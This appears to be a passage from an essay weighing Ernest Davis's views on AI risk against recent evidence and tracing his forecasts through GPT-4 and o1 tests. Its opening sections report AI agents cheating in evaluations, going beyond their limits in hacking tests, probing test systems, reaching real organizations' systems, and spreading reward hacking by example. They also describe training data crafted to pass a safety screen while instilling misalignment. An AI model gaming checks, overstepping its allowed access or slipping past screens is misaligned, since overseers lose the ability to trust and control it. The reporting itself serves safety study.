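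OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences, even among one company's models, suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers build and train a model, which fits Davis's diagnosis of bad design. However, Gray Swan lists cheating under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risks.

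The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that training matters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set limits. AISI counts it as cheating if the model exceeds those limits or breaks a rule. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

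Some of this may be misunderstanding. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said that the rules allowed it. A model that really believes this has the kind of poor understanding that Davis worried about. But AISI also saw cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead. Those cases look much more like Bensinger's machine, which knows the rule and does not follow it.

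*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes close to testing Davis's idea that one can simply instruct a machine to behave. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks, first with no warning, then with an instruction to solve them legitimately, and finally with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four showed cases in which a warning increased cheating. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the system that ran the test. Instructions help, but 8.5% would be an alarming failure rate for a rule like the one about the admirable dead.

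### Faults in the design and faults in the goals

Cheating has also caused trouble outside the tests. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation in the July break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. That error is incompetent design in Davis's sense, and a correct configuration would have prevented the harm.

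A similar incident at AISI fits that explanation less well. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the figure does not apply to the models customers use. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

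In these cases the danger comes from both wrong goals and bad design, and the two are connected. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well with a grader, which may be a program or another model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that this training is the main reason models come to seek the grader's approval. Working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well on almost any task. If this is right, a flaw in the training design gives the model a wrong goal. It would then be fair to call the problem either a design failure, as Davis might, or misalignment, as Bostrom might.

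The distinction still matters for the remedy. Davis wanted engineers to design for failure, and there is some evidence that better training works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten significantly, held up in models more than four times as large, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But researchers can already measure these problems, so the result does not remove Bensinger's worry about the ones they can't. Anthropic adds that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

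Ordinary quality control may also miss the fault. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked Claude for training data that could pass a safety screen and still leave a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, since Claude could practise against the screen, which is only one of several defences Anthropic uses. Still, an engineer could check the training data carefully and end up with a model that has the wrong aims.

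Rejecting bad work does not contain the problem either, at least when agents can see what others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Engineers who design for failure would therefore have to plan for faults that spread by example, which does not happen with parts such as brakes.

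Most of the harm users report from AI agents is small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An automated classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. Cheating to finish an assigned task is also very different from the malevolence Davis had in mind. But AISI warns that even if models cheat no more often than they do now, more capable ones may do greater damage and be harder to catch.

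## How have large language models changed his expectations?

Davis gave his most definite forecast in August 2019, when he told AI Impacts that he would be surprised if AI matched human ability in all areas within 50 years. In his 2013 essay, he had looked only a couple of decades ahead and leaned, with some hesitation, towards expecting slow progress.

His reasons in 2019 were mostly about method. Nobody knew how to give computers a basic commonsense understanding of the world, or how to represent the meaning of a sentence or of a scene in front of a camera, and nobody had a good theory of learning. Most researchers were working on deep learning, which trains a large neural network on examples of a task, with very little knowledge built in. Davis did not think this work was aimed at those problems. He thought the field would need "a major turnaround", and that the problems would take decades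 to solve even after that.

Davis's guess of 50 years was reasonable if he was right about deep learning. Most of his argument for a long wait depended on deep learning being unable to pick up common sense without a turnaround.

### What would have changed his mind

Davis said that startling progress towards understanding would shorten his timeline and make the safety problem harder. He would also reconsider if some kinds of AI system naturally developed their own goals, or if people started developing such systems uncontrollably. He added that the amount of malice among hackers always amazed him, especially when they acted for mischief rather than money.

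Long asked what a huge stride towards understanding would look like. Davis mentioned his 2016 article "How to Write Science Questions That Are Easy for People and Hard for Computers". A paper reporting a system that answered all such questions would impress him. So would a program that could read a basic story or watch a film and answer questions about it. In 2013, he had thought this was out of reach.

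Davis did not say how well a program would have to do on the stories and films to succeed, or by how many years he would shorten his forecast if one did.

### The email of May 2019

Language models had already beaten one test of common sense by the time of the interview. Davis had helped design the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun test described earlier, so that a program could not pass it without common sense. In *What has surprised me in computer technology* (2022), he recalls loudly assuring everyone he knew that the challenge was safe until language researchers "repented" and turned to methods based on explicit knowledge. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan emailed him that a system built by Kocijan and his colleagues had scored 75%, where guessing gives about 50%, and Davis jumped out of his seat. The best systems had passed 90% by the time he wrote the essay, but he considered Kocijan's result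 the breakthrough because it established that language models could do better than chance. He admits in the essay that he had been "way overconfident".

The email came three months before the 50-year forecast, so Davis already knew that a method he had dismissed had beaten his own test. He still told Long that the field needed to turn around.

One defence is that the test turned out not to measure common sense. Leora Morgenstern, who designed it with Davis, told Communications of the ACM that a vast collection of sentences contains enough statistical information to determine what the pronouns refer to, and that this information reflects some part of commonsense knowledge. She still thought the programs clearly lacked common sense, which would let them connect ideas that are far apart in a text or that nobody has written down. Davis said in the same article that he did not think the field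 had very good metrics.

Discarding a test is reasonable once it proves to have a shortcut. But Davis had also predicted that no statistical shortcut would work, and he was wrong about that regardless of what the schemas measure. The 50-year forecast relied on the same kind of judgement about what deep learning cannot do, so the email was a reason to be less confident in that forecast.

Critics often complain that skeptics replace each test as soon as a machine passes it. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends Davis and Marcus by arguing that scientists need more sensitive instruments as they learn more about a phenomenon. That is a good reason to use new tests to find out what a model understands. It is less helpful for forecasting, because how quickly models pass the old tests is itself evidence.

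### Human-level AI without insight

Davis wrote the 2022 essay because friends had said that anyone shown the latest AI in 1980 or 1990 would have concluded that human-level intelligence was close. He disagreed. He thought his younger self would have been impressed, but that a fair demonstration would have included the weird failures, which would have shown that there was a long way to go. He would have been surprised, though, that researchers built the programs by training them on vast quantities of data with almost no knowledge put in beforehand. He had not foreseen that this approach would beat symbolic reasoning, and still found it "extremely counterintuitive".

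In the essay, Davis is candid about his mistakes. Around 1984 he told his wife that they would not live to see anything like YouTube or Netflix. In 2010 he would have bet long odds against a machine winning *Jeopardy* within ten years, and Watson won the next year. He also underestimated the pace of progress on the Winograd schemas. But an essay about surprises will naturally collect failed forecasts, and Davis also lists areas where he had expected more progress, such as computer security and the use of AI to explain the human mind.

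Davis ended the essay by recalling that forty or fifty years earlier, he and others had hoped AI would progress alongside psychology and help solve old problems about language, science and learning. Little of this had happened, he wrote, and if this continued, people might end up with human-level AI and no significant insight into any of these subjects.

Davis meant this as a complaint about science, but it conflicts with what he said in 2019, when he thought the current direction was unlikely to solve the main problems without a major turnaround. He now accepted that it might lead all the way to human-level AI. He gave no date or probability, so this is not a new forecast. The possibility still matters for safety because his remedy for dangerous AI was good engineering, and engineers who do not understand how a machine works will find it harder to anticipate how it might fail.

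### Verdicts on GPT-3 and GPT-4

Davis's published judgements of particular models were much less accommodating. In August 2020 he and Marcus published "GPT-3, Bloviator" in *Technology Review*. They had tested GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and found that it often misunderstood basic reality in ludicrous ways. They concluded that it had only "a tunnel-vision understanding of how words relate to one another".

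In 2022 Davis helped Marcus draw up a list of tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to human-level AI. Elon Musk had said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, describe the tests, of which a machine would have to pass at least three:

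- Watch a film and explain who the characters are, what they want and why they are in conflict.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Cook competently in any ordinary kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The first two are stricter versions of the conditions Davis had given Long. The bet belonged to Marcus and Vivek Wadhwa, who matched Marcus's stake. The Next Web (2022) presents the film and novel items as Marcus's predictions that AI will still fail them in 2029. Davis helped with the list, but that does not mean that he agreed with the date.

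By October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a former research director there, were arguing that AGI had already arrived because the latest language models performed competently even on tasks they hadn't been trained for. Davis and Marcus disagreed in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). They pointed out that the models could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training data presumably explained both. They also argued that a technology can be useful for many things without being intelligent. Physicists created the World Wide Web to share scientific papers, for example, and it turned out to be good for shopping too.

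They thought it more likely than not that AGI was still "at least a few paradigm shifts away". This resembles the turnaround of 2019, but it is harder to test because they did not define a paradigm shift. A year later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which is a language model trained further to work through a problem before answering. Whether the forecast looks better or worse depends on whether one calls o1 a paradigm shift or a refinement of the underlying language model.

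### The same 105 problems, a year apart

In the summer of 2023, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also tested GPT-4 themselves, on 105 original science and mathematics problems at high school and college level. Davis and Aaronson (2023) report in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* that they wrote the problems before they had any experience with the system and started a new chat for nearly every one. They tested GPT-4 twice, first with access to Wolfram Alpha and then with Code Interpreter, a tool that let it write and run programs.

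Davis wrote 32 "arbitrary numerical" problems, which combine elementary science with fairly tedious calculation, and 53 "calculation-free" problems, which a person with general knowledge can answer without pencil and paper. Aaronson wrote 20 "motivated numerical" problems, which are of more natural interest. In September 2024 Davis repeated the test with a preview version of o1 and reported the results in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024). The table gives the number of completely correct answers.

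| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical (32) | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free (53) | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical (20) | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| All (105) | 47 | 53 | 90 |

In about a year, the score rose from roughly half to 86%. Davis and Aaronson had compared GPT-4 to a middling undergraduate, but Davis compared o1 to a strong mathematics or physics major with a calculator and access to Wikipedia. Developers have long since replaced these models, but such a large jump is hard to reconcile with his 2013 view that accuracy tends to plateau.

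Davis and Aaronson said their problem sets were too small and haphazard for statistically valid conclusions. The questions had been online for a year when Davis tested o1, although he doubted this explained much of the improvement. He also ran only three of the twelve questions about the order of cities on a map, assuming from o1's method that it would get the other nine right.

Most of o1's mistakes involved spatial reasoning. Eight of the calculation-free problems ask what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. During a lunar eclipse, an astronaut in the Sea of Tranquility sees the Earth's night side blocking the Sun. The model answered the Sea of Tranquility questions correctly, but gave the same answers for an astronaut on the far side, where the Moon itself hides the Earth. Eleven years after Davis's example of the eclipses on consecutive days, a much better machine still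 made elementary errors about the Sun, Earth and Moon.

Other correct answers may have been partly luck. One group of seven yes-or-no questions asks whether people could live at certain distances from each other and from bodies of water, and the model got six right. Random guessing would get at least six right with probability (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 1/16, so Davis did not take the result as proof of understanding.

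The map questions are more revealing. Davis asked whether a tour of three cities, such as Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec, runs clockwise or counterclockwise. People picture a map. The model looked up the coordinates and applied a formula for the signed area of a triangle:

A = ½[(x₂ − x₁)(y₃ − y₁) − (x₃ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁)]

A negative area means clockwise. With longitude as x and latitude as y, Caracas is at about (−67, 10), Amarillo at (−102, 35) and Quebec at (−71, 47). The area is ½[(−35)(37) − (−4)(25)], or about −598, so the tour is clockwise, which is correct. But the method treats the Earth as a flat map cut down the middle of the Pacific. Davis pointed out that it would give the wrong answer for San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, because Tokyo is far to the right of San Francisco on that map, although the shorter route is to the left.

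Like the programs that solved the Winograd schemas, o1 reached the right answers using a procedure that Davis had not designed the questions to test. He did not know whether it had found the procedure in its training data or assembled it from other procedures, which would be a considerable feat of reasoning, and he thought it would be very hard to find out.

### The commentary of 2025

Davis gave the improvement less weight in his next judgement. In January 2025 he and Marcus returned to their main theme in *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*. They used several of o1's errors, including the one about the astronaut on the far side of the Moon, to argue that language models lacked a robust understanding of the external world. They didn't mention the 90 correct answers. They conceded that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but argued that developers could fix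 any particular mistake and new ones would keep appearing.

In the essay, Davis and Marcus also examined two other approaches to common sense. The first, physical simulation, works well for video games. They argued that it suits only prediction tasks where precision is useful, and that it needs an accurate physical model and accurate information about the scene. A household robot often lacks that information. The second approach is to learn physics from video generators such as OpenAI's Sora. They thought Sora's output was closer to a visual collage than to a model of objects with lasting properties, and saw little reason to expect a robot to rely on it.

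In the essay, Davis and Marcus also made a testable prediction that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would not work well until there was major progress in common sense. They thought this might require a wholesale change in approach. As evidence, they cited TheAgentCompany, a test in which the best model completed 24% of 175 office tasks. When one agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask on the company's chat system, it gave another user that colleague's name.

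They took this as a failure to distinguish the real world from the world of software. It also looks a lot like the cheating described in the previous section. If the agent understood that it was asking the wrong person, better common sense would not have helped.

By late 2026 the prediction about agents looks too pessimistic, at least for work on computers. For example, the agents that Chen and colleagues tested developed better methods for training safe models than experienced researchers did. Either agents can do demanding work without the progress that Davis and Marcus thought necessary, or much of that progress came without the change of approach they expected.

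Davis and Marcus also wrote about AI and mathematics in 2025. A February piece on Davis's list calls AlphaGeometry2, a geometry system from Google DeepMind, an "impressive accomplishment, but still a long path ahead". In April he and Marcus published "Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated" and a critique of a graph of AI progress, which they said in the title "hardly makes sense". In May Davis commented on AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that uses language models to discover algorithms. In July he and Marcus wrote about the gold-medal results of DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

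### His conditions in late 2026

The Olympiad results are hard to reconcile with Davis's 2019 account of deep learning. Both companies' systems worked within the contest's time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

Davis did not include advanced mathematics among the things that would change his mind. He had always defined AI's central problems as the tasks that people find easy, and Olympiad problems are the opposite. He could therefore accept the medals and still say they do not show common sense. But he had also expected the methods of 2019 to stall without a change of direction, and they have not stalled in mathematics, which depends heavily on reasoning.

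Evidence on everyday reasoning is more favourable to him. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary language models on problems where everyday and textbook logic either agree or differ. For example, a parent tells a child, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars." Most people take this to mean that the child gets nothing for not mowing, but in formal logic the promise leaves that case open. The reasoning models were nearly perfect where the two kinds of logic agreed, but matched everyday reasoning much less well where they differed. This fits Davis's view that machines are strong on formal problems and weaker on what people take for granted. However, a model that gives the textbook answer may have misjudged which kind of answer was expected, which is a smaller fault than failing to understand the situation.

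In 2019, Davis set a modest condition for understanding stories: a program should be able to read basic narrative text and answer questions about it. Chatbots now do this routinely. The 2022 list requires a reliable grasp of whole novels and films, including what the author leaves unsaid, but it sets no pass mark, so people can argue indefinitely about whether a model has met it. In 2024, o1 already answered all but five of the calculation-free science problems, though Davis had asked for a system that got everything right.

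By his own account, there is reason to shorten the timeline, and he said a shorter timeline would make the safety problem harder. It is unknown whether he has drawn that conclusion. No statement by Davis on existential risk since 2023 is known, whether in an interview, an essay or an open letter. The closest title in his list of *Presentations* is a January 2024 talk, "The Short-term Risks of Artificial Intelligence". According to his *Book and Article Reviews*, he has also reviewed books about the AI industry for *SIAM News*, a publication for mathematicians, including Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* in October 2025. Marcus has been more outspoken, and told PBS News in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough to make AI safe, but he was speaking for himself. Davis's last known estimate of the danger from autonomous AI is less than 1%, which he gave in 2019.
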